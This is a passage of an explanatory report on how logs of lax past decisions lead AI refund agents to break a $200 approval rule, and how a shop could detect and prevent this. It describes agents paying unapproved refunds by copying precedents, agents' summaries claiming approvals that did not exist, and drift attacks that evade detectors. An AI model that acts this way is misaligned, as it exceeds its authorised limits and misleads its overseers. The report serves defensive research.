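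Lax colleagues may matter more than this experiment showed. Some models complied so rarely to begin with that they had little room to get worse, and each condition had only 25 trials. The regulation appeared as a neutral notice, not as a command. The agents also read only one remark about one purchase, whereas a refund log may contain many lax decisions. The large effect of the fine may have occurred only because the agents revised their estimate of what a violation would cost, since the remark put the fine at $4,800, twice the figure in the mildest version of the notice.

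Mentioning a penalty can even reduce compliance. Gemini chose a certified supplier every time when the regulation was a plain command, but only 34% of the time when Okamoto and colleagues added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Gemini apparently treated the fine as a cost worth paying.

Together, these studies make it likely that a log of clerks' lax approvals would sway some refund agents despite a written rule. They can't show how often any particular agent would be swayed, because none of them involved refunds or gave the agent an approval record to check.

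### Three logs for the refund agent

The shop can measure the effect by writing three logs of the same twenty requests. Fourteen are refunds under $200 that clerks paid, and one is a refund above $200 that a manager approved and a clerk paid. The other five are above $200 and have no approval. Only the treatment of those five differs:

| Log | What the clerks did with the five requests | Later entry |
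|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Held them | None |
| Lax | Paid them | None |
| Sanctioned | Paid them | Finance reversed the payments and disciplined the clerks |

After reading one of the logs, the agent receives the request for $250 for the broken lamp, again without approval. Each trial should use a new session, so that the agent's own earlier decisions can't influence it. The later entry should not repeat the $200 rule, because a reminder alone might improve the agent's behaviour. The entry also should not give a dollar amount for the punishment. The clerks' names should be new to the agent, because otherwise it might be following a clerk it has learned to trust.

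A fourth, baseline log with no large refunds would show whether the lax log makes the agent worse or the compliant log makes it better.

These are some possible results, with invented rates of improper payment:

| Compliant log | Lax log | Sanctioned log | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | The clerks' conduct has little effect on requests like these |
| 1% | 20% | 1% | The agent copies laxity unless it sees that somebody objected |
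| 1% | 20% | 12% | The sanction helps, but the payments still act as examples |
| 1% | 20% | 20% | The agent copies what the clerks did and ignores what followed |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | The agent follows the rule reliably only after seeing it enforced |

The second result is only partly reassuring, because a real log may leave out the objection, and the agent would then be reading the lax version. In the third and fourth cases, the shop could delete the five payments from the log and test the agent on what remains. Vaid's results suggest that deleting the payments might work better than marking them as mistakes, but Vaid did not test deletion. Softer changes to the record had little effect. Removing the "accepted" and "rejected" labels reduced the number of agents that copied the record only from 81 of 84 to 74. In GPT-4.1, copying fell from 86% to 80% when a header stated that the record was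 for information only.

A low rate after the compliant log doesn't prove that the agent understands the rule, since it could be copying the holds. The shop should also send it a $245 refund with a valid approval. If the agent holds that one too, it has probably learned to hold large refunds rather than to check for approval.

Telling the third result from the fourth takes many trials. With 200 independent requests per log, a fall from 20% to 12% has a 95% interval of about 1 to 15 percentage points. The test also needs logs of different lengths. In Chen's game, two rounds of history had nearly their full effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, but the effect on GPT-4.1 was still growing after ten. The shop could also attribute the same decisions to another agent or to the agent being tested, because an agent that resists its own precedents may still follow another agent's. Vaid found that all 84 agents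 copied a violation attributed to a teammate, compared with 72 of 84 when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

If the agent pays after reading the lax log, the shop can ask it how clerks usually treat such a request and whether the shop's rules allow the payment. The shop should put these questions to separate copies of the agent, because asking them could change the decision. If the agent answers that the rules forbid the payment but pays anyway, it can state the rule and is copying the clerks instead. If it answers that the rules allow the payment, the log has changed how it describes the rule.

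## Telling legitimate change from manipulation

The three prepared logs show how an agent reacts to a history that the shop wrote. In real use, the log changes every day for reasons nobody knows in advance. A shift in refunds may come from the customers, the staff, the agent's own earlier decisions or someone trying to change the baseline. The shop often has to respond before it can be sure of the cause.

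### Two causes of the same stream

Suppose the shop usually gets three claims a week for broken lamps, then gets 74 in one week. A supplier may have used weak packaging, or a group of fraudsters may have found a claim that works. Either way, the log gains 74 rows with the same product, reason and amount.

Researchers who study data streams distinguish covariate drift, in which the mix of cases changes, from concept drift, in which similar cases come to have different correct answers. An increase in the share of claims that are for lamps is covariate drift, which is visible in the requests. Concept drift may not be visible there, because the share of lamp claims that are false could rise from 2% to 40% while the requests look exactly as they did before.

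Better statistics can't remove this problem. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, constructs two worlds in which a fraud team would observe exactly the same things today, including every outcome confirmed so far. In one world, none of the payments now going through automatically is fraudulent, and in the other, all of them are. Any monitoring rule would give the same answer in both, so no rule can guarantee that the current risk is below a limit without assuming how fast fraud can change.

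### Why confirmed fraud arrives late

A fraud label confirms whether a transaction was fraudulent. Labels usually take 30 to 180 days to arrive, according to Solozobov's *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Many come from chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment that the cardholder disputes. Han, Jiang and colleagues, who work on payments at Ant International, note in *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) that chargebacks can arrive months after the transaction.

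The rules allow for such delays. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* (2024) lists a limit of 120 days for fraud disputes. EU law gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, but they must report it without undue delay once they know of it. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-665/23* (2025), a card user who delays deliberately or through gross negligence can lose the refund even within the 13 months. Some reports come much faster. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator based on Brazilian central bank statistics for instant payments, 35% of fraud reports have a median delay of 20 minutes and the rest have a median of five days.

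Refund abuse may take longer to confirm, because the shop is the victim and finds out only through its own checks, such as a courier's investigation or the quarterly audit.

Late labels also make recent weeks look safer than they were. Suppose the shop receives ten false claims every week and confirms two of them within a week, five within a month and all ten within six months. Its chart would show a steep decline, from ten frauds in the week six months ago to five a month ago and two in the latest week. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a similar chart, on which confirmed fraud levelled off while the number of flagged users kept rising.

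The shop can count breaches of the $200 rule on the day they happen, because the record already shows whether a manager approved a refund when the agent pays it. Establishing whether the claims were honest takes months.

### Drift without an attacker

If the agent's decisions go into the log that it later reads, its mistakes can feed on themselves. As a toy model, take the violation rate to be the share of unapproved requests above $200 that the agent pays in one period:

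next violation rate = p0 + s × current violation rate

Here p0 is the rate when the history contains no violations, and s is how strongly past violations carry over. If the rate settles, it settles where the next rate equals the current one, at p0/(1 − s). These are the results for p0 = 2%, starting from a clean history:

| Period | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
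| 2 | 3.0% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 13.0% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 17.6% | 33.2% |
| Eventually | 4% | 20% | 100% |

Once s reaches 0.98, the rate climbs to 100% instead of levelling off below it. The last two columns differ little over the first five periods, so the shop could hardly tell from early results whether its agent's rate is heading for 20% or 100%.

A high s also prolongs the effect of a single bad week. If a burst of improper payments adds 10 percentage points to the rate, 5.9 of those points remain five periods later with s = 0.9, but only 0.3 with s = 0.5.

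The shop can estimate p0 and s from the compliant and lax logs. The violation rate in the compliant log is zero, so the agent's violation rate after reading it is p0. The rate in the lax log is 100%, so the agent's rate after reading it is p0 + s. If the agent pays 1% of the time after the compliant log and 20% after the lax one, s is 0.19 and the rate settles at 1.2%. For s to be 0.9, the agent would have to pay almost every time after reading the lax log.

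The model assumes that the agent's response rises in a straight line. The curve from Bigelow and colleagues is S-shaped, and an S-shaped response can have two stable rates, one low and one high. A burst of bad decisions could then move the agent from the low rate to the high one, and it would stay there even after the burst dropped out of the log.

### Evidence that ordinary use changes behaviour

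In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, had them debate or read, then asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. In tasks where the choice of tool implied a position, both models changed about 40% of their choices.

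A refund agent reading its log is more like a model reading a text than a model in a debate, which is an open attempt to persuade. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions and 23.3% of its actions, while GPT-5 changed 13.5% and 10.1%. A refund agent may change less, because these models are from 2025 and no rule settles political questions. When one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another, stated positions changed early, but actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. The shop should therefore test what its agent does as well as ask whether it accepts the rule.

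*TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save lessons from ordinary tasks. Nobody attacked the agents, and the feedback on whether each answer was right was always accurate. After each stage, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agents on a fixed set of cases on topics such as safety and privacy. GPT-5.2, using a memory system called ReasoningBank, passed 75.8% of 298 tool-use cases before it had any memories and 58.1% after 500 tasks.

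The other results were mixed. With the same memory system, GPT-5.2's score fell only from 81.3% to 79.8% in science and barely changed in coding. With a different memory system, its tool-use score rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. Cheng and colleagues describe a trade-off in which agents gain ability but lose trustworthiness. The agent with the steepest fall doesn't fit that description, because it also did slightly worse on the tool tasks than GPT-5.2 did without a memory. A builder can't use these results to predict whether a particular agent will get worse, but they do show that it might, even without an attacker.

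### Detectors that track errors

The oldest drift detectors track how often a system is wrong. Each time a label arrives, the detector records whether the decision was right, then compares the recent error rate with the earlier one and raises an alarm if the gap is too large. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes several versions, including the Page-Hinkley test, which compares current accuracy with the average over older cases, and ADWIN, which uses a window of recent cases that grows while the data is stable and shrinks when the data changes.

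These detectors can catch concept drift, but only after the labels arrive. They can also raise an alarm when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision on 1% of honest claims and 20% of false ones. If the share of false claims rises from 1% to 10%, its overall error rate rises from 1.2% to 2.9%, even though it treats each kind of claim as before.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) avoids this by tracking the two error rates separately. Its detector raised no excess false alarms when only the mix of cases changed. The paper also uses the model's own probabilities to estimate results for cases that still lack a label, but this corrected for the delay only partly and depends on those probabilities being accurate. Fraud can also be too rare to measure every week. If 1% of the shop's 280 weekly requests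 are false, about one week in 17 contains no false claims, and the detector should then report no score for false claims instead of a perfect one.

### Comparing this week with a frozen window

A detector that needs no labels can compare recent requests with a frozen window, a stored set from a period that the shop has already checked. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The shop sorts the requests into bands and calculates, for each band:

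(recent share − frozen share) × ln(recent share / frozen share)

The PSI is the sum over all the bands. For the week with 74 lamp claims, it might look like this:

| Refund amount | Frozen weekly average | This week | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 168 (60%) | 165 (47%) | 0.031 |
| $50 to $200 | 98 (35%) | 100 (29%) | 0.013 |
| Above $200 | 14 (5%) | 85 (24%) | 0.305 |

The total is 0.35, well above the usual alarm level of 0.2, which Solozobov describes as an industry rule of thumb.

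In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), Solozobov tested a combination of such measures on about 590,000 card transactions. The combination detected every change in the inputs but never a change in the outcomes alone. The second result was certain in advance, because a monitor that uses only inputs can't detect a change that leaves them the same. It does confirm that adding more such monitors won't reveal false claims that look like honest ones.

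The main drawback of testing for drift is false alarms. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) at American Express write in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that controlling false positives is extremely challenging when labels are late. Running ten independent tests a week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm that week. Even a real change may not matter. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none was operationally meaningful. A frozen reference window also becomes outdated. In 11 years of loan data, ordinary change eventually pushed Solozobov's combined severity score to its maximum.

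*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that attackers tailor their changes to the system they want to defeat, while most detectors assume drift is independent of that system. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) constructs streams that drift substantially without raising an alarm, by exploiting which windows of data the detector compares. The number of alarms also doesn't measure the damage an attack does. In *Online AutoML* (2026), the number of alarms under poisoning varied widely with the type of classifier and the kind of attack.

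A separate detector can still make an attack harder. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks that had to fool a malware classifier and also stay out of the 500 files that a drift detector sent to human analysts. Larger changes to the files generally fooled the classifier more often. But against one detector, they could lower the attack's overall success because the altered files looked unusual. Adding more poisoned files sometimes had the same effect. On one dataset, attacks succeeded much more often when the detector relied on the classifier's internal representation, which is another reason to keep the shop's detector separate from the refund agent.

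### Auditing a random sample

To learn whether claims that look ordinary are honest, somebody has to investigate some of them. Deng recommends choosing them at random, because cases that already look suspicious don't represent the rest. The upper limit on today's risk is then the limit from the audits plus an allowance for what may have changed since:

limit today = limit from audits + largest assumed monthly rise × average age of the evidence in months

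Suppose the shop audits four payments a day, waits 30 days for each result, and finds no false claims in 300 audits. With 95% confidence, the rate of false claims during the audited period was below about 1%. Collecting 300 audits takes 75 days, so the evidence is about 68 days old on average. If the shop assumes that the rate can rise by at most half a percentage point a month, the upper limit on today's rate is about 2.1%.

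The shop has to choose the assumed monthly rise because it can't be estimated from the data. The audits also take staff time. In Deng's simulations on three fraud datasets, a system could automate 67% to 84% of decisions, but people still had to review 24% to 46% of all cases. Those figures assume that the risk doesn't change.

### Replaying reference cases

Reference cases are fixed requests with known answers. At regular intervals, the shop gives each case to a fresh copy of the agent that has the current log and memory but can't move money. The shop compares the agent's decisions with the known answers and keeps the results out of the log, so the test doesn't create new precedents. It also runs the same cases with a saved copy of an earlier log. If the agent does badly with both logs, the likely cause is a change in the model, the instructions or the tools.

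This method measures the agent's behaviour directly, without waiting for fraud labels. Cheng and colleagues used much the same method to find the fall in GPT-5.2's tool-use score. No study appears to have tried it on refunds.

Suppose the agent normally pays 2% of unapproved reference requests, and the shop runs 100 of them each week. If the runs are independent, an alarm set at six or more improper payments a week would go off falsely about once in 65 weeks. It would catch a rise to 12% in more than 98% of weeks, but a rise to 4% in only about one week in five. Adding up results over several weeks helps detect slow drift. Weekly counts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would not set off the alarm, but they total 14 in 400 runs, and a total at least that high would occur only about 3% of the time if the rate were still 2%.

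Reference cases can't reveal a problem they don't contain, such as a planted marker, and they don't show whether this week's customers are honest.

### Removing suspect examples

When the reference cases fail, the shop can look for the cause by deleting suspect rows from a copy of the log and rerunning the cases. It should also try deleting the same number of ordinary rows, because a shorter log may itself change the result. Tian and colleagues ran a similar test with a single look-alike.

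The effect may also be spread over too many rows to show up when the shop deletes one at a time. In the worked example for the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, deleting one of sixteen unapproved payments lowers the chance of another only from 50% to 47%, which is too small a change for any practical test to detect. Deleting all sixteen lowers it to 2%. The shop should therefore delete suspect rows in groups before trying them individually.

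Geng and colleagues found an effect spread even more widely across the texts. When they masked up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each political question, Grok 4 still changed its position in 83% to 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. In other conditions, the shift rose or fell without a clear pattern. They conclude that the texts' broader framing caused the change, although their measure of relevance may have missed some sentences that mattered.

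Testing rows by deleting them also produces false positives. If the shop tests twenty harmless rows one at a time at the 5% level, it should expect to flag one of them by chance. And a row that does influence the agent may be legitimate, like decision 11.

### One week at the shop

In the week of the 74 lamp claims, the shop receives 350 requests, 85 of them above $200. Managers approve 56 of the 85. On Thursday, with approvals running late, clerks pay five without one. The other 24 reach the agent unapproved, and it holds 21 and pays three, all after Thursday. The agent reads the last 200 decisions, which go back four days at this week's pace, so all eight unapproved payments are in its log on Sunday evening. The shop then has these results, all of them invented:

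| Check | Result | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| PSI for refund amounts | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Fraud confirmed among this week's claims | None | Too early to use |
| Unapproved payments in the record | 8 | 1 |
| Reference cases wrongly paid, current log | 11 of 100 | 6 |
| Reference cases wrongly paid, last Sunday's log | 2 of 100 | 6 |
| The same, current log without the eight payments | 3 of 100 | 6 |
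| The same, current log without eight ordinary rows | 10 of 100 | 6 |
| Random audit of lamp claims | 19 of 20 genuine, 1 unresolved | None set |

Solozobov lists several responses to an alarm, from more manual review to a full rollback, but leaves each organisation to work out which result calls for which response. The shop could use these rules:

| Recent requests | Reference cases, current log | Reference cases, saved log | Response |
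|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Pass | Pass | Keep updating the baseline |
| Unusual | Pass | Pass | Freeze the baseline until audits explain the change |
| Either | Fail | Pass | Roll back the agent's log |
| Either | Fail | Fail | Stop the agent's payments and check the model, instructions and tools |

The shop has to decide what to do about two baselines, the log that the agent reads and the figures that the shop's software uses to judge what is usual. It should restore last Sunday's copy of the log. The agent pays 11% of the unapproved reference requests with the current log and 2% with last Sunday's, and most of the difference disappears when the eight payments are removed. The shop should then rerun the reference cases and send the eight payments for review.

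The shop should freeze its figures for what counts as usual. The auditors traced 19 of the 20 lamp claims they checked to one badly packed shipment, so most of the claims in the surge are probably legitimate. But with one doubtful claim in 20, the false-claim rate could still be as high as about 25%, which is too high for the shop to start treating 74 lamp claims a week as usual. Until more audits come back, reviewers will have to check the lamp claims that the software flags, and some honest customers will wait longer for their money.

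These checks can't show whether the clerks were rushed or were helping somebody. The shop can roll back the log without knowing which, because the eight payments influence the agent either way. But it needs to find out before it lets those clerks' decisions back into the log.

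## Making decisions rest on the record

Restoring an earlier log removes eight bad precedents, but more can appear on the next busy Thursday. For a lasting fix, the shop has to stop past payments from influencing whether the agent may make a new one, and the most dependable place to do this is outside the model.

### A limit in the payment software

Payment software can check every refund against the record before any money moves, whatever the agent has concluded. The shop's software could add the new refund to earlier refunds on the same order and reject it if the total exceeds what the customer paid. If the total is above $200, the software would look for a manager's approval that names this order and covers the amount, and hold the refund if there isn't one. The software has to use the total because otherwise somebody could split a $250 refund into two payments of $125.

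*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of four designs, with 60 trials each. An operator asks for an immediate $1,200 refund, and the agent should refer the request to somebody else. In one design, the refund tool had no limit of its own, and the refund went out 54 times. Two designs with several agents handled the request properly 57 and 54 times, but their software would not have stopped the payment if the agents had made a mistake. The fourth design had a ceiling in the platform, which held in all 60 trials.

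That perfect result mostly confirms that the code worked. The two multi-agent designs are more informative, because their good behaviour depended entirely on the model and could disappear with the next model update. This test didn't involve a misleading log, but a ceiling works the same way whatever led the agent to propose the payment. If clerks' refunds also went through the shop's software, the software would have held decisions 7, 13, 16 and 19, and they would never have become precedents.

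A check like this can cover more than amounts. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a program that compares an agent's proposed refunds and order changes with trusted evidence and a formal policy written in Lean, a proof-checking language. The policy can include conditions on earlier actions, what the user has seen and whether somebody has already attempted the operation. In *Agentao* (2026), a similar check can allow a call, deny it or ask for confirmation. A broad permission should not override a narrower restriction, so a general permission to refund broken goods would leave the $200 limit in place.

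The check still depends on the facts it receives. Software can compare $250 with $200 exactly, but it can't tell whether the lamp was broken. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of such guardrails, warns that the judgments guardrails rely on may be wrong and does not promise safety in every sense. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines code that checks facts from the tools with a separate decision model whose verdict must pass a probability threshold.

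The limit also wouldn't stop requests backed by a false approval in the record, or most ordinary abuse. In a normal week, 266 of the shop's 280 requests are for $200 or less, so they don't need approval.

### Showing the current status

If the only safeguard is a limit in the software, the agent may keep proposing refunds that the software rejects, or tell customers that money is on its way when it isn't. The shop can reduce these errors by putting the relevant part of the record, such as "Approval for this order: none", beside each request. Tian and colleagues removed most of the effect of an earlier correct release by writing each item's status beside it.

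They also tested a more practical version, a tool that lets the agent look up an item's true status. The tool removed most of the effect across six models, but it adds one exchange per item, and two of the models completed fewer ordinary items when they had it. On new kinds of tasks, it worked in three of the four models where the researchers could judge the result. They left out Nemotron-3.5 because the tool had added violations in the control queues.

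Tian and colleagues point out that a system with the true status could block the action itself. The shop should both give the agent the status and have the system block the action, since the status helps the agent explain a hold to the customer and the block works even if the agent ignores the status. The software should read the record again at the moment of payment, in case a manager has since withdrawn an approval.

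### Judging each release again without the history

A clean-context gate has the same model check a proposed release again without the earlier items in its context, and allows the release only if the model still classifies it as permitted. This adds one model call per release. Unlike a status field, the gate doesn't require anyone to work out the answer beforehand, so it could help with rules that are hard to turn into code.

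The table shows how much of the precedent effect each measure removed. The last column is for Paired Decision Distillation, a training method that the next part explains. An asterisk means the model failed a check on how it handled ordinary items.

| Model | Status lookup | Clean-context gate | Paired Decision Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 97% | 82% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 54%* | 64%* | 100% |
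| GLM-4.7-Flash | 100%* | 64%* | 99% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 100% | Not tested | 100% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 119% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 98% | 102% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67% | 100% | 100% |

A figure above 100% means that, with the measure in place, the model broke the rule less often after a look-alike than after an ordinary item.

The gate did not help granite-4.2-8B, possibly because a second judgment helps only if the model judges the item correctly without the history. Across the models, the gate also led agents to ask the user about ordinary items more often. It worked on new kinds of task in three of five models. The shop would also have to keep its log and long-term memory out of the clean context, and Tian and colleagues' tests included neither. The gate also excludes earlier refusals, so each time a customer resends a request, the model has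 another chance to misjudge it.

The experiments tested three other measures that leave the model's weights unchanged. One blocked any release that the agent would not have made with a few earlier items removed from its history. It worked in all four models tested, but two of them failed a check on ordinary items. Another rewrote the agent's decision on the look-alike as somebody else's, which helped in six of seven models but not when the task changed to approving timesheets. The simplest, an instruction to check each item's status, removed most of the effect in one experiment but did not work in a second, so the shop shouldn't rely on a sentence in the prompt.

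### Paired Decision Distillation

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's replies. Tian and colleagues designed Paired Decision Distillation for the precedent effect. It uses a teacher that earlier decisions barely affect, and its training queues contain the exact situation in which students fail.

Each training queue includes a restricted item and a look-alike, and their order varies. Every queue also has a mirror, in which the same restricted record appears with its restriction lifted. For instance, if a queue contained a $2,400 refund without approval, its mirror would contain the same refund with approval. A student that learned to refuse every large refund would therefore get the mirrors wrong.

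The teacher was Qwen3.8-27B, one of the least affected models in the main test. It worked through 384 queues and their 384 mirrors once each. The student was trained on the teacher's replies, not on the correct labels, so it would also learn any mistakes the teacher made. The method therefore stops before training if the teacher releases more than 19 of the 384 restricted items. A filter removes conversations with badly formed replies but doesn't check whether the decisions were right.

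Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. Here, only four of the teacher's turns in each conversation count towards the loss: its decisions on the look-alike, the restricted item and one ordinary item, and one turn in which it moves on to the next item. For one conversation:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)

Each p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's reply at one of those turns, given the teacher's conversation up to that point. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to give the same four replies. Training leaves the student's original weights fixed and changes only a small, removable set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter. Training each adapter used 2,808 examples and took from under an hour to about a day on one graphics card, depending on the model.

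The researchers trained 11 of the 13 models from their main test. On new queues of the same kinds, nine had a safe rate of 100% after a look-alike, while GLM-4.7-Flash reached 99.9% and Gemma-4-E4B 99.99%. Before training, Nemotron-3.5's rate was 47.1%. All 11 models released the look-alike at least as often as before training, so they did not achieve these rates by refusing everything.

Variations on three of the students show which parts of the method matter. The figures are safe rates after a look-alike:

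| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | granite-4.2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 79.3% | 81.8% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No released look-alike in the queues | 93.8% | 97.7% | 42.1% |
| Actions of a strongly affected teacher | 36.5% | 36.5% | 38.5% |
| Loss on every teacher turn | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Training without the look-alike left granite-4.2-8B much less safe than it was with no training. Using a bad teacher did even more harm. Using every turn gave no more protection than using the four chosen turns, and it took over four times as long.

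Tian and colleagues then checked for side effects with three benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, no student lost more than 2 points, and every result stayed within the preset 4-point margin. On XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that can sound dangerous, every student stayed within the 5-point margin, and MiniCPM5-2B's refusal rate fell by 11.6 points. Results were less reassuring on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. GLM-4.7-Flash lost about 4 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 7.6, so its loss could exceed the 5-point margin. In one of two runs, Qwen3.5-4B's loss could also slightly exceed the margin.

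A harder test used timesheets and maintenance orders, which had not appeared in training. The improvement carried over in eight models, three of which the researchers assessed as a group. Training removed 98.5% of Nemotron-3.5's 53-point precedent effect, but only about 9% of Nemotron-Cascade-2's 23-point effect, even though it had made Nemotron-Cascade-2 perfectly safe on the familiar tasks. Jais-3-7B also had a poor result, but that model had almost no effect to remove on these tasks. MiniCPM5-2B showed no clear effect to begin with. The new tasks came from the same generator as the training queues, so a real shop's requests could differ more.

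The method needs access to the model's weights, which a shop that rents a commercial model may not have. Tian and colleagues also trained against correct precedents, not a log full of improper payments. A shop that can't retrain its model could still borrow the pairing idea by placing approved and unapproved refunds close together among its labelled examples, in both orders. Nobody appears to have tested whether this has the same effect.

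### Developers' rules on the authority of context

AI developers publish rules for how their models should treat what they read. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions may come from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users. Each instruction has a level of authority, which the model should use to settle conflicts.

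An early version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked tools below users. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz quotes its rule that, by default, a model must treat any instructions in tool outputs, attached files or quoted text as information. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the latest version with its predecessor and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

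The October revision also adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In Mowshowitz's summary, models should adjust to context without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the revision is meant to help models use good judgment where their instructions give no guidance, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI also asks models not to get around a restriction through indirect action or delegation, which would rule out having a second agent make a refund that the first is not allowed to make.

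Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment. It gives Claude factors to weigh in most situations and keeps absolute prohibitions for a few. This may work well in unusual cases, but a shop wants its $200 limit applied the same way every time.

Neither company promises that its models will always behave as described. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI site, quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

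A rule against following embedded instructions would not solve the shop's problem, even if the agent obeyed it perfectly, because a row such as decision 7 contains no instruction. The agent could treat the row as information, as the rule requires, and still infer that the shop pays such claims. A rule against overgeneralising is more relevant, but the model must still work out which generalisations go too far. And if the model treats context as evidence of what people want, it could take four paid refunds as evidence that the shop wants large claims paid.

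The shop can state the missing rule in its own instructions, telling the agent to use past decisions to learn what to expect but only the record to determine what it may pay. Telling agents to check each item's status has had mixed results, so the payment software should enforce this rule too.

### Asking a person

The shop's software should decide when the agent asks a manager, by comparing the record with the baseline. If the agent asked only when it was unsure, it could miss forbidden requests. Several of the agents that Tian and colleagues tested misjudged such requests as allowed, so they would have had no reason to ask.

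A refund may look usual but lack an approval it needs, as with the $250 lamp, and a manager then has to decide whether to authorise it. If a refund has every approval it needs but looks unusual, someone should check whether the claim and the approval are genuine.

The manager should see the amount, the order and the approval field directly from the record, because agents' summaries have claimed approvals that did not exist. The manager's screen should also leave out how often the shop paid similar claims, because those precedents could mislead the manager too.

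About two requests a day exceed $200, so reviewing them is little work for a manager. In the week of the lamp claims, however, 24 large requests reached the agent without approval, and a manager who faces many near-identical requests may start approving them without reading them. It would be better to investigate the shipment once and then approve a list of named orders. Tian and colleagues measured how often agents asked questions, but no people took part in their experiments, so the results don't show how well managers would decide.

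### Would this make the agent too rigid?

A critic could object that such measures make the agent too rigid to recognise a good exception. If an angry customer has an email from a manager promising $250, a hold looks petty, and such delays lose the shop goodwill.

The objection is partly right. The status tool and the clean-context gate both disrupted ordinary work in some models. A strict limit will also block a proper refund if the manager approved it by phone or email and nobody entered the approval. The delay should be short if the software shows what is missing. In *LEANGUARD*, a rejected call comes back with feedback that lets the model correct it. The refund agent could ask the manager to enter the approval and then try again.

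The rule still allows approved exceptions, so an approved $900 refund for a sofa passes the same check that stops the unapproved lamp. The agents trained with Paired Decision Distillation also became safer without blocking more approved items, so an agent can be cautious about one request without becoming more cautious about others.

Relying on past cases can itself make a model too strict. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), which covers the same experiments as the paper by Yao and colleagues, reports approval rates of 44.1% after past cases correctly marked as approved and 28.7% after cases correctly marked as denied. The rate was 55.1% in a related experiment without past cases. Comparing separate experiments is only suggestive, but even a log of properly approved refunds might lead an agent to reject some valid requests.

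The objection is strongest when the rule is wrong for the case. Suppose a storm destroys a lorry full of parcels and the managers can't be reached. The shop could let a named senior employee authorise emergency refunds, with a reason and an expiry date in the record. Otherwise, staff may work around the limit, and their workarounds would become new bad precedents.

The shop's paired test already counts how often the agent holds approved refunds. Once the agent is in service, the shop should also measure how long customers wait for those refunds.

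### History for scrutiny, the record for permission

The shop can still benefit from its history if past decisions can add a check but never remove a required approval. Its software would first use the record to determine whether payment is allowed, then compare the request with the fast and slow baselines. The agent would receive both results but not the raw log.

| Request | The record | Compared with the baselines | What happens |
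|---|---|---|---|
| $64, changed mind | Below the limit | Usual | The agent pays |
| $160, phone accessory | Below the limit | Far above the usual $40 | A person reviews the claim first |
| $245, charged twice | Approved for this order | Usual | The agent pays |
| $900, broken sofa | Approved for this order | Rare | A person confirms the approval, then the agent pays |
| $250, broken lamp | No approval | Usual this week | The agent holds it and asks a manager |
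| $250, broken lamp, fifth claim from one address | No approval | Unusual | The agent holds it, and staff investigate the address |

The agent can also use history to decide what to ask. If audits have traced most of the broken lamps to one shipment, the agent could ask the customer for the batch number. A claim for a lamp from another batch should be checked more closely. A matching number would make the claim more believable, but the refund would still need a manager's approval.

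The shop can test this arrangement by running its reference cases twice, taking the baselines once from the compliant log and once from the lax log. The amount of checking may differ between the runs, but neither should produce an unapproved refund above $200. The shop should also count the improper refunds that the agent proposes and the software blocks. If it counts only completed payments, an agent that has started proposing such refunds every day will look as safe as one that never does.

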